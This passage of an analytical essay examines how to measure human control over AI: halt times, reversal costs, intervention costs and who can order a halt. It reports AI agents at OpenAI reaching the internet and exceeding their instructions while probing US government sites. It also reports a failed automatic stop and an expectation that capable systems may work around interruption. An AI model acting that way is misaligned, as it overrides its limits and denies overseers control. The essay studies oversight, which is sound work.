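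The same ratio of checking time to building time can produce very different amounts of review debt. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months and each review takes six. With one review team, a queue forms. After two years the developer has built six models and the team has checked three, and it will finish checking the sixth 16 months after that model was ready. With two teams, each review can start immediately and finish six months after the model is ready. Checking takes one and a half times as long as building in both cases, but the delay grows only in the first. A developer could also get an excellent ratio from a one-month review that left the most serious finding unresolved.

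For this reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to state in advance what they must complete before the next major step, such as particular tests and a review of serious incidents. This rule would determine when to pause, and the two numbers would show how much pressure the reviewers are under. A developer could publish all of this without waiting for its competitors or a new law.

Developers could also manipulate the numbers by starting the first clock late, stopping the second early or narrowing the review. Rosenbacke and colleagues would eventually have an outside supervisor run both clocks, with access to the raw records. Even accurate numbers would not show whether a review reached the right conclusions or how quickly harm could occur. A six-month review may be acceptable for a model that stays on closely monitored servers, but far too slow for one whose weights anyone can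 download.

### Halting quickly and redirecting slowly

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. The government cited a demonstrated way of bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic considered this bypass narrow and already known. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do so, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites.

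The 90 minutes are a deadline rather than a measured time, and they cover only the stages after the order arrived. They leave out how long officials took to learn of the bypass, judge how serious it was and decide to act.

Making the models available again took much longer. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the bypass, and then restored access in stages. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order, or about 300 times the 90 minutes. The government had in effect asked for a redirection, in which the models would keep running for some users but not others. Anthropic could only halt them for everybody, which was quick because it didn't require telling users apart.

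A quick redirection may also fail. After opening a security incident on 5 July, OpenAI's responders took only about five and a half hours to bring a rebuilt server online with the known weaknesses blocked. Less than two days later, the agents had found another way to the internet. The response was fast if measured to when the fix went live, but response time should be measured until someone has confirmed that the fix works.

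Fast halts can be dangerous too. An escalator that stops suddenly can injure the people on it, and operators have to shut down a chemical plant in the right sequence. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk AI systems "in a safe state", but Perez argues that such rules rarely specify what a safe state is.

Suppose a hospital can switch off its dosing system in one minute but needs three hours to bring in enough staff to set doses by hand. The system sets 200 doses an hour, ten of them wrong. Patients would miss 600 doses if the hospital switched it off immediately, or receive 30 wrong ones if it waited for the staff. Switching off immediately is better only if a wrong dose does more than 20 times as much harm as a missed one. For less harmful errors, the hospital's real halt time is three hours. A measure should therefore record both how quickly a system can be halted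 and how quickly it can be halted safely.

### Averages, worst cases and drills

An average response time can hide the incidents that do the most harm. Suppose a company halts 99 incidents in ten minutes each and one in 48 hours, for an average of about 39 minutes. If every incident doubles in size every six hours, the 99 short ones barely grow before the company halts them, but the long one grows to 256 times its initial size and accounts for about 72% of the total harm. Assuming that every response took 39 minutes would underestimate the total by a factor of more than three.

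The worst cases may also come outside business hours, as happened to the Swiss air force. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 20 September all fell on a weekend. The one on 19 July came shortly after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Four alerts are too few to show that weekend staffing caused the delays.

Averages also leave out incidents that nobody stops. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept in the analysis. If only one incident in five ends with a stop, there is no median response time, however quick those stops were. Some of the others were probably over before anyone could intervene, as when a chatbot gives a single harmful answer. Published response times should be accompanied by the number of incidents that continued without a stop.

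The same analysis suggests that the obstacle to stopping an AI system depends on the kind of harm. In cases where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. A better off switch would therefore help more with a runaway agent than with an unfair benefits system that no official has the power to suspend.

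Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop AI "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it, and they want independent observers at the tests. In September 2026, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. Two days later, OpenAI's automatic stop failed, a problem that such a test might have revealed beforehand.

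A drill that begins with an order to stop leaves out the stages in which the staff went wrong during the alert on 27 June, when they could have stopped the test and chose not to. To test those stages, the organisers have to introduce a realistic fault without warning the people who are supposed to find it. Perez expects sufficiently capable systems to work around attempts to interrupt them, so the results may still be too optimistic if the system in the drill cooperates.

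A drill may also cover only part of a system. Stan notes that large models run in data centres around the world, some of which the developer may not control. If nine sites stop within a minute and the tenth takes a day, the halt time for the whole system is a day.

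## What it costs to undo a deployment

Many consequences of using an AI system remain after it is shut down. A health ministry might switch off a faulty dosing system in minutes, but hospitals could take years to rebuild their ability to set doses without it.

Lawmakers have paid little attention to what happens after an AI system is stopped. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specifies when people may restart it or what they must preserve when they stop it.

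### Reversal cost, residual loss and sunk cost

Reversal cost can include labour and time as well as money. Residual loss is whatever even the best reversal can't restore. Suppose a hospital group paid £30 million for its dosing system, and returning to manual dosing would require £10 million of retraining, new protocols and changes to other software. The reversal cost is £10 million, and any lasting injuries to patients are part of the residual loss.

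The £30 million is a *sunk cost*, which means that the group can't get it back whether or not it keeps the system, so the money is no reason to keep it. Economists often call an investment irreversible when its cost is sunk, as Cass Sunstein explains in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). But sunk cost and reversal cost can be very different. A firm that replaces its translators with a free chatbot has almost no sunk cost, but it may have to spend a lot to rebuild its translation team.

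Reversal cost also excludes the benefits that the hospitals lose without the system, which count toward the intervention cost. Reversal cost is similar to Collingridge's cost of the remedy, except that a remedy may repair a system without removing it.

Adding reversal cost to residual loss would hide the difference between a deployment that costs £10 million to undo completely and one that costs £1 million to undo but leaves 50 people dead.

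### Degrees of irreversibility

A measure of reversibility has to specify which options people want back, because in one sense nothing can be reversed. Sunstein gives the example of a couple who spend July in Greece and can never spend that July anywhere else. The hospitals want to be able to set doses safely without the AI system, but they don't need to recreate every detail of how they worked before.

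Once people have specified the options, they can ask how much restoring them would cost. Sunstein suggests that irreversibility may be a continuum based on this cost. People can often restore developed land, sometimes at great expense, but they can't bring back someone killed by air pollution. He also notes that an irreversible loss can be trivial, like the loss of a wisdom tooth. A measure should therefore record both whether a loss is permanent and how bad it is.

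Sunstein treats some losses as *incommensurable*, meaning that what people lose is different in kind from money or anything else they might receive in exchange. His main example is the extinction of a species. No payment replaces the species, though this doesn't make it infinitely valuable, and people still have to decide how much to spend on saving it. Payment doesn't replace a patient who dies either, so listing such losses by kind is more informative than converting them all into pounds.

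Jan Peter Bergen, who has written on the ethics of nuclear technology, proposes that a technology is reversible only if people can both stop developing and deploying it and undo its undesirable outcomes. Orders for new nuclear plants in the United States stopped in the late 1970s, but the existing plants kept producing waste. Similarly, a government could ban new AI dosing systems, but the ban would not restore the skills nurses had already lost.

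### When it is better to wait

People considering a deployment that is hard to undo may do better to wait until they know more about its effects. The value of the information they gain by delaying an irreversible decision is called *quasi-option value*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, credits the concept to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) and to Claude Henry (1974). Arrow and Fisher considered whether to log a redwood forest. Authorities who preserve the forest now can still allow logging later, but they can't get it back once it is logged.

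Suppose deploying an AI system now yields a benefit of 10 in the first year. People then learn whether the system is good or bad, which are equally likely. A good system yields a further 40, while a bad one does 60 worth of harm. The expected values are:

- Deploy now, with no way to undo it: 10 + ½ × 40 − ½ × 60 = 0.
- Wait, then deploy only if the system is good: ½ × 40 = 20.
- Deploy now, and undo it at cost *c* if it is bad: 10 + ½ × 40 − ½ × *c* = 30 − *c*/2.

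If people had to make a final decision today about an irreversible system, deploying it and rejecting it forever would both be worth 0. Waiting is worth 20, so the quasi-option value is 20.

If people can undo the deployment, deploying now is better than waiting only when the cost of undoing it, *c*, is less than 20. Deployment is worth 25 when *c* is 10, 10 when *c* is 40, and nothing when *c* is 60, the same as if it were irreversible. When *c* is above 60, people would do better to put up with the harm than to undo the deployment.

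Any loss that remains after a deployment is undone matters as much here as the cost of undoing it. If that loss is *r*, deploying now is worth 30 − (*c* + *r*)/2. Deploying a system that costs only 5 to withdraw but leaves a loss of 25 is worth 15, which is less than waiting.

The calculation assumes that people will learn whether the system is good even if nobody deploys it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed it too. This assumption is often false for AI, because some problems appear only once people use a system. If people learn nothing by waiting, waiting is worth 0 in this example, and deploying now is better whenever the reversal cost is below 60.

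A small trial can provide much of the information at much less risk. Suppose the developer deploys 1% of the system, with no way to undo even that. The trial yields 0.1 in the first year. After that, a good system is fully deployed and yields 40, while a bad one loses 0.6. The trial's expected value is 0.1 + 20 − 0.3 = 19.8, almost as much as waiting for free information. But a trial in one hospital may not reveal harms that occur only on a large scale, and it may end before any nurses have forgotten how to set doses.

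Waiting can also cause losses that nobody can reverse. Sunstein points out that in climate policy, delay lets greenhouse gases accumulate, while early action commits money that people can't recover. If an AI system would save lives this year, some people will die because of the delay. If the first-year benefit in the example were 40 instead of 10, even an irreversible deployment would be worth 30, compared with 20 for waiting.

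Economists have found it hard to establish how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which this value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But in a survey of 158 people about improving the water in an Iowa lake, the cost of giving up the chance to learn more was over 75% of the average amount they would pay for the improvement.

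### Published weights

A model's weights can spread too widely to recall even if the developer never meant to publish them. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about two weeks someone had posted them online for anyone to download, and copies kept spreading despite Meta's requests to remove them.

Once others have copies of a model, no amount of money is likely to make the developer its sole holder again. How much that loss matters depends on what the model can do. If it can only write mediocre poems, the loss matters little. If it helps people find flaws in hospital software, hospitals can fix the flaws without recalling the model, and the cost of fixing them is a better guide to the damage than the number of copies. People may use an old model less once better ones are released, but it remains just as capable of harm.

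A developer can't run a trial by publishing 1% of a model's weights, but it can offer the model on its own servers first, see how people use it, and publish the weights later if the results are reassuring. The evidence will be incomplete, because people who have the weights can remove safeguards that users of the hosted version can't. Even so, hosting the model first lets the developer still choose whether to publish, a choice it would lose by publishing first.

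Publishing a model can make it harder for the public to undo a deployment, but it also makes it easier for users to undo a withdrawal. A hospital with its own copy can keep using the model after the developer withdraws it, whereas a hospital that relies on the developer's servers can't.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users objected, including some who had built their work around the older model and others who had become emotionally attached to it. The next day, OpenAI promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and it did so within days. OpenAI could easily undo the withdrawal because it still had the weights and the means to run them.

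The deployment itself was harder to undo. People had been using GPT-4o for 15 months, and switching it off did not return them to their situation before its release. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though with hundreds of millions of users, that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. It also said that complaints about the model's earlier removal had influenced the design of newer models.

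A developer can bring back a retired model for as long as it keeps the weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights costs little compared with training a model again, and it lets the company restore a model it should not have withdrawn. It does not help users who want to stop depending on a model.

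### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have sometimes required companies to destroy models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

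In December 2023, the FTC announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

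These orders take away something the company gained from its misconduct, but they can't reverse all the harm. According to the FTC, Rite Aid's employees followed customers around shops, searched them and accused them in front of friends and relatives. Deleting the model prevents it from misidentifying anyone else, but it doesn't undo those searches and accusations.

Deletion is also hard to verify, because a company can't easily prove that no copy of a model remains. Everalbum had to confirm its deletions in a sworn statement, which creates a legal risk for anyone who lies but doesn't reveal a forgotten backup. Inspectors who search the servers they know about may still miss a contractor's copy or a newer model trained on the deleted model's output. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) counts losses that people can only partly repair as irreparable, and adds that outsiders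 may never know whether a repair was enough.

Deleting a model can be a mistake. If a court later overturns the order, the company must train the model again, and investigators may have lost evidence of how it behaved. A regulator that is unsure of its case could instead order the company to stop using the model and place a sealed copy with an independent custodian. The regulator could order deletion later, though someone could steal the copy in the meantime.

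### Lost skills

An organisation may have the legal right to stop using AI and still be unable to do without it. The people who once did the work may have left or lost some of their skill.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for finding adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before the tool was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies they did without the tool was 22.4%. The study compared different patients at different times, so lost skill may not explain the whole fall. But it suggests that switching off a tool may not restore people's earlier performance.

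Staff turnover can erode the skills needed to undo a deployment, and the loss can go unnoticed for years. Suppose a hospital group has 200 nurses who can set doses by hand and needs 80 of them to do so safely in an emergency. It introduces an AI system and stops training new nurses in manual dosing. If 15% of the trained nurses leave each year, about 89 remain after five years, and the group can still go back to manual dosing at once. After six years about 75 remain, which is too few, and after ten years about 39. To go back at that point, the group would have to train 41 more, and it may have trouble finding teachers.

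Nothing went wrong during those ten years, and the dosing system may have worked perfectly. A manager who looked only at the group's current performance would have no reason to notice that going back was becoming harder.

### Why reversal becomes more expensive

Undoing a deployment costs more as the technology becomes entrenched. Bergen traces this to many small decisions that each cost something to undo. For example, when hospitals adopt an AI dosing system, they buy pumps compatible with it, insurers write rules that assume AI dosing, and nursing schools drop a course. Because these decisions depend on one another, the total cost of undoing them can grow much faster than the number of hospitals using the system.

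Some of these commitments are physical, and others are rules or shared expectations. Bergen argues that such commitments can, in theory, lock in a technology before many people use it. A government that has promised to automate its hospitals and reorganised its health ministry to do so may find it hard to change course, even if only a few hospitals have installed the system.

Reversal costs don't always rise. They may fall if a competitor introduces a compatible product or engineers develop better tools for moving data. But an organisation can't count on either, and its trained staff will eventually retire.

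### A scale for buried waste

Engineers who bury radioactive waste have a working example of reversibility by degree. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012), from an intergovernmental body within the OECD, sets out a six-stage scale for waste in deep underground repositories. Retrieval becomes harder and more expensive at each stage. A hospital could use a similar scale for its dosing system:

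| Stage | Radioactive waste | Possible equivalent for the dosing system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In storage, before disposal | The hospital tests the system, but nurses set all doses |
| 2 | In an underground disposal cell | The system sets doses in one ward |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | The system sets all doses, but nurses still practise manual dosing |
| 4 | In a sealed zone of several cells | Practice has ended, and other software depends on the system |
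| 5 | In a closed repository | The hospital has discarded its manual protocols, and most trained nurses have left |
| 6 | In a closed repository in the distant future, as the packages slowly degrade | Nobody at the hospital has ever set doses by hand |

The scale only ranks the stages, so the step from stage 2 to stage 3 need not cost as much as the step from 4 to 5. It mainly helps people discuss what they will give up by taking the next step before they take it. The Nuclear Energy Agency considers retrieval possible even at stage 6, though it would be a major engineering project. National programmes that provide for retrieval try to avoid making it unnecessarily difficult, but they don't aim to make it easy or free.

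Waste engineers accept the loss of retrievability because sealing a repository makes its safety depend less on human supervision. A hospital that discards its manual protocols may save money, but its dosing system still needs supervision, and the hospital has fewer people who can provide it.

Bergen criticises the agency's approach even for waste. Keeping waste retrievable is useful if the repository performs worse than expected, or if future engineers find a use for the waste or a way to make it less harmful. Both become more likely over time, but retrieval also becomes harder. The same problem can occur with AI if its most serious effects emerge only after the hospital has reached stage 5.

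Late retrieval can be expensive, as it is at Germany's Asse II salt mine, which contains about 47,000 cubic metres of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste. The mine is unstable and salt water is leaking in, so the law requires the federal disposal company, BGE, to remove the waste. BGE has estimated that preparing to start will cost around €4.7 billion, give or take 30%. That is about €100,000 per cubic metre before retrieval begins, although it includes the cost of keeping the mine open and preparing for emergencies.

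BGE planned in 2020 to begin retrieval in 2033 but abandoned that date in April 2026 (BGE, *Construction of Asse 5 shaft pushes back retrieval*, 2026). The geology had proved more difficult than expected, and the company had been slow to acquire land for a new shaft. It now expects the shaft's lifting equipment to be ready in 2039 and has no new start date for retrieval. More detailed planning had shown which tasks could not begin until others were finished, dependencies that a simple list of costs can easily miss.

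### Estimating the cost of going back

The most direct way to estimate the cost of undoing a deployment is to undo a small part of it. In a *rollback drill*, one hospital ward might return to manual dosing for a week while managers record how long the change takes, how many extra staff it needs and how many errors staff make. An hour-long drill would test whether the ward can stop using the system, but would show little about whether it could keep working without it.

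Managers can't estimate the cost of a full reversal by multiplying the result of a one-ward drill by the number of wards. Suppose one ward needs four trained nurses to return to manual dosing and borrows them from elsewhere in the hospital group. If 50 wards had to return together, they would need 200, but after five years without training the group would have only 89, so the full reversal would fail even if every ward had passed the drill separately.

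It therefore makes sense to also count the trained staff and test whether they can still do the work. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which depends on maintaining expertise, institutional knowledge and ways of deliberating together. A hospital group could report how many nurses passed a manual dosing test in the past year and how many it would need in an emergency.

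If a drill would be too dangerous or the old procedure no longer exists, managers can estimate the *replacement cost*, which is what they would pay to rebuild the procedure or buy an equivalent service. Quotes from suppliers and training colleges are a starting point, but a quote for one hospital may be far too low if a faulty update forces every hospital in the country to hire the same people at once. Managers should therefore state how many organisations they assume will undo the deployment at the same time, how long the work will take and what losses will remain.

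The full report behind the retrievability scale, by the Nuclear Energy Agency (2011), describes how engineers can keep such estimates realistic. They plan for specific situations in which someone might need to retrieve the waste. They also test the equipment and reassess the plan as underground conditions and the available technology change. After closure, they try to preserve records and keep qualified staff. The agency also warns that retrieving the waste can be more dangerous for workers than leaving it in place, so a plan should compare the risks of both.

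Before engineers partly backfill a repository, one strategy in the report may require them to show that they can still reach the waste. A hospital could likewise require a successful rollback drill before it ends manual training or discards its protocols. If the drill failed, the hospital would still have nurses who could explain why.

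## What an intervention costs those who make it

A hospital may leave a faulty AI dosing system running even if nurses can still set doses by hand. Halting the system could mean paying for extra staff, cancelling operations and breaking a contract with the supplier. The hospital would face these intervention costs even if it never went on to reverse the deployment, and they can make intervening too expensive, even when it is possible.

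### The price of using power

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl says that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He describes this power along four dimensions. The *base* is the resources A can draw on, such as a ministry's legal authority over a supplier. The *means* is how A uses them, perhaps by threatening a fine. The *scope* is what A can get B to do, which might include halting a dosing system but not publishing its code. The *amount* is how much A's action changes the probability that B does it.

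Dahl imagines that the US Senate has a 40% chance of raising taxes if the President appeals for this on television, and a 10% chance if he doesn't. Dahl's measure of the President's power is the difference, 0.3, however likely the President is to appeal. If appeals lose him so much support that he makes one only a tenth of the time, the overall chance of a tax rise is 13%, only 3 percentage points higher than if he never made any.

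In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* (1962), the economist John Harsanyi argues that a measure of power must also include the *opportunity costs* of both sides. He calls the value of what A gives up to acquire or use power over B the *costs* of A's power, and what B would lose by refusing to comply the *strength* of A's power.

Suppose two health ministries can each order a supplier to halt its dosing system. In both countries, an order raises the chance of a halt within a day from 5% to 95%, so the amount of power is 0.9. A halt costs the first ministry £2 million and the second £400 million. If a fault will do £50 million of harm, only the first ministry has good reason to give the order.

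The supplier's costs matter too. If it faces a £30 million fine for refusing, it does better to comply when complying would lose it £10 million, but better to pay the fine when complying would lose it £80 million in contracts. In the second case, the ministry can no longer count on a 95% chance of a halt. The supplier might also threaten to leave the country. Harsanyi developed a separate measure, based on game theory, for cases like this in which each side can put pressure on the other.

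### A curve instead of a total

A *cost curve* shows the largest share of AI activity that people could halt for any given amount of money. It is a more informative measure of control than the cost of halting all AI activity, because people rarely need to halt all of it. Whoever draws the curve has to choose a unit of activity, such as computing power or the number of decisions, and state how long the halt would last.

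Suppose that halting all AI activity for a month would cost £100 billion in each of two societies. In the first, every 1% of activity would cost £1 billion to halt. In the second, 90% of activity is for uses such as advertising and entertainment, which would cost £10 billion in total to halt. The other 10% runs hospitals, payments and the power grid, and would cost £90 billion to halt.

| Maximum cost | Share the first society can halt | Share the second society can halt |
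|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | 1% | 9% |
| £10 billion | 10% | 90% |
| £55 billion | 55% | 95% |
| £100 billion | 100% | 100% |

The second society can halt far more activity for any sum below £100 billion. But the curve is based on halting the cheapest activities first, and the fault may be in more expensive ones. If it affects hospitals, payments and the power grid, and these make up 10% of activity in both societies, halting them costs £10 billion in the first and £90 billion in the second.

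When two societies have the same total cost, the one with perfectly even costs always has the lowest curve, because unevenness gives people less costly activities to start with. A society could therefore improve its curve by making its hospitals more dependent on AI and its advertisers less dependent. To avoid this limitation, it needs a separate curve for each serious danger, covering only the systems that people would have to halt.

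As with reversal costs, adding up separate estimates can produce a total that is far too low. If a country has two dosing systems, halting one might cost £1 million because hospitals can switch to the other, but halting both might cost £500 million.

### Kinds of cost, and who bears them

Several different costs can discourage an intervention, and they often fall on different people:

| Kind of cost | Example | Who mainly bears it |
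|---|---|---|
| Lost services | Patients wait longer while nurses set doses by hand | Users and those who depend on them |
| Lost competitive position | Customers move to a rival during a pause | The developer and its investors |
| Legal liability | A hospital sues its supplier for withdrawing a system | Whoever ordered or carried out the halt |
| Political cost | Voters blame a minister for cancelled operations | The minister and the governing party |
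| Coordination | Developers spend months negotiating a joint pause | Everyone who takes part in the talks |
| False alarms | A hospital halts a system that was working properly | The same people as in a real emergency |

An intervention can also harm people it was not meant to affect. The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic targeted foreign nationals, but American users also lost access.

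False alarms are often worth their cost. Suppose halting an AI system costs a hospital group £200,000 and prevents £10 million of harm if the fault is real. Halting then makes sense whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2%. At that level, about 49 of every 50 halts would be unnecessary. The policy would still be reasonable, but a manager who ordered that many unnecessary halts might lose the authority to order more.

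A cost deters an intervention most when whoever makes the decision has to pay it. Suppose halting a faulty dosing system costs £60 million and prevents £100 million of harm to patients. If the supplier makes the decision, it must pay the full £60 million to halt the system, but would owe patients only £10 million in compensation for leaving it on. The supplier therefore has a £50 million reason to keep the system running, even though the country would gain £40 million from a halt. If 60 million people instead shared the cost equally through taxes, each would pay £1, and an official deciding on the halt would have almost no personal financial reason to avoid it.

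People who lose nothing by intervening may do so too readily, since others suffer the consequences of their mistakes, but it can still make sense to protect those who intervene. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the *andon cord* in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line without being punished. This protection removes most of the personal risk for the worker who notices a problem, though the stoppage is no cheaper for Toyota. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the people who can stop an AI system to have something to lose if they fail to do so.

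A society needs two cost curves for halting an AI system, one for the total cost to everyone and one for the cost to whoever can order the halt. If the total is low but the decision-maker's cost is high, compensation or legal protection may be enough to make intervention likely. If both are high, the society needs a less costly way to do without the system.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an agent in training got online. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. It later restarted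 training with tighter security and no internet access (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

OpenAI's spending plans suggest an upper limit on the value of the computing power it left idle during the pause. In July, the company told investors to expect a compute bill of $856 billion, up from about $600 billion in February (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). If that sum were spread evenly over five years, eleven days of computing would cost about $5.2 billion. The pause almost certainly wasted far less, because OpenAI's spending is still growing, the pause did not shut down its public services, and staff could give idle processors other work.

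Permanent safeguards may use more computing power than an occasional pause. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August. An eleven-day pause lasts about 3% of a year. If the pause and the monitoring applied to the same work, the monitoring would use over six times as much computing power in a year as the pause left unused.

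A developer's larger loss from pausing may be falling behind competitors. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks earlier in the summer. Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

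The September pause is evidence that a leading developer can stop some of its most important work without anyone else's agreement. But it lasted only eleven days and customers kept their existing services, so it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI could sustain a six-month pause or withdraw a product that hospitals depend on.

### The cost of slowing down alone

In September 2026, several leaders of AI companies called for slower progress. OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory should keep scaling up at maximum speed (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

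Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others. Their summary of the leaders' position, that none of them can slow down alone, is therefore false if taken literally. A company that pauses while its rivals continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. The obstacle is the cost of slowing down alone, which an agreement could reduce.

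Suppose a three-month pause would cost a developer £200 million if its rival also paused, but £2 billion if the rival carried on and took its customers. If the developer values the safety work it could do in that time at £1 billion, it will pause with its rival but not alone. An agreement between them would make the pause worthwhile even if the technology for stopping AI did not improve. Much of the extra £1.8 billion would go to the rival, so pausing alone would cost society much less than it would cost the developer.

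*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) similarly argues that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators whatever its competitors did, but he said that limiting the rate of progress would require coordination across the industry. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

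That support may carry a political cost. President Trump rejected the proposal, saying it would help China, and later told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Condon reports that he had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI. An American official who favoured a slowdown would therefore have to oppose the president, even if the slowdown cost the public very little.

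In November, Anthropic on its own adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's. The gap is consistent with a high cost of acting alone, though Anthropic may have had other reasons to start with a shorter wait.

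Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading can't show what the delay will cost, particularly as investors may have expected new laws to slow Anthropic's competitors too. But the rise is a reason to doubt that slowing down always lowers a company's share price.

Long-term spending commitments can make delays more dangerous for a developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The company needs revenue to make the payments, so a delay that reduces revenue could threaten its survival. Payments it must make whether or not it pauses are not themselves a cost of pausing.

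### When a high cost reflects a real benefit

People may decline to halt an AI system because it is useful. Nobody would say that a city has lost control of its water just because shutting off the supply would be ruinous. Similarly, a society that understands the risks of AI and keeps using it for its benefits may be exercising control.

Amodei argues for continuing to develop AI, which he expects to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He believes developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

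Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such decisions to the industry, noting that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This doesn't refute Amodei's argument, and Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But a company's choice to continue is poor evidence that the public would choose the same. Karpf also argues that regulation shapes the incentives behind the race, so governments can change some of the costs that companies treat as fixed.

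We can separate the benefits of a system from the effects of depending on it. Suppose an AI dosing system saves 100 more lives a year than nurses with good manual procedures would. If those procedures still work, halting the system for a year leads to 100 more deaths. If the hospitals have abandoned them, halting it might lead to 1,000. Only 100 of those deaths reflect the benefit of using AI, and the other 900 result from losing the alternative. A society could prevent most of those 900 deaths by maintaining its manual procedures while still using the system.

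### Ability and willingness

A measure of control that combines people's ability to halt AI systems with their willingness to bear the cost can show a loss of control when only their preferences have changed. Suppose people in a country come to like the systems more and become less willing to halt them. The measure would fall, even though they could still halt the systems at the same cost as before.

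Leaving out cost would be just as misleading. A government that could halt an AI system only by letting a tenth of its population starve is in a worse position than one that could do so for £1 million. Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it will do. That distinction applies here, but some costs are so high that they limit both.

The cost curve describes what people could do at each price, without assuming which price they would pay. Willingness to pay can then be a separate figure, such as the most a ministry would spend to stop a specified danger. Two ministries with the same curve have the same ability to intervene, but if one would spend up to £1 billion and the other up to £10 billion, they would probably act differently in an emergency. Their budgets also matter, because £1 billion may be a small expense for one country and more than another can raise.

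Willingness is hard to measure in advance. Officials may promise to halt a dangerous system whatever the consequences, then hesitate when hospitals begin to close. They may also accept far greater losses than they expected once people start dying. Past interventions are better evidence, but only about similar situations. Investors and regulators can learn little from an eleven-day pause in training about how a company would respond to a danger that required a year-long pause.

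A ministry's control can also depend on whether others believe it is willing to order a halt. If a supplier thinks the ministry will never accept the cost of a halt, the supplier has less reason to fix faults before the ministry threatens one. The ministry could make its threat more believable by keeping manual procedures in working order, which would make a halt less costly.

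## How many actors are able to intervene

The breadth of control depends on how many actors can intervene and how independent they are of one another. If only the health ministry can halt an AI dosing system, patients depend on the ministry noticing a fault and being willing to act on it. If hospitals, regulators and courts can also halt it, one of them may act when the ministry doesn't.

### Decisive coalitions

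Some actors can intervene alone, while others need help. A *decisive coalition* is a set of actors who can together bring about an outcome, whatever everyone else does. It is *minimal* if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. If any three of five regulators can order a halt, a group of four is decisive but not minimal, because three of them would be enough.

In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1971), the sociologist James Coleman measures the *power of a collectivity to act* as the share of all possible coalitions that can act. Five regulators, for example, can form 2^5 = 32 coalitions, including the empty one, because each regulator is either in or out.

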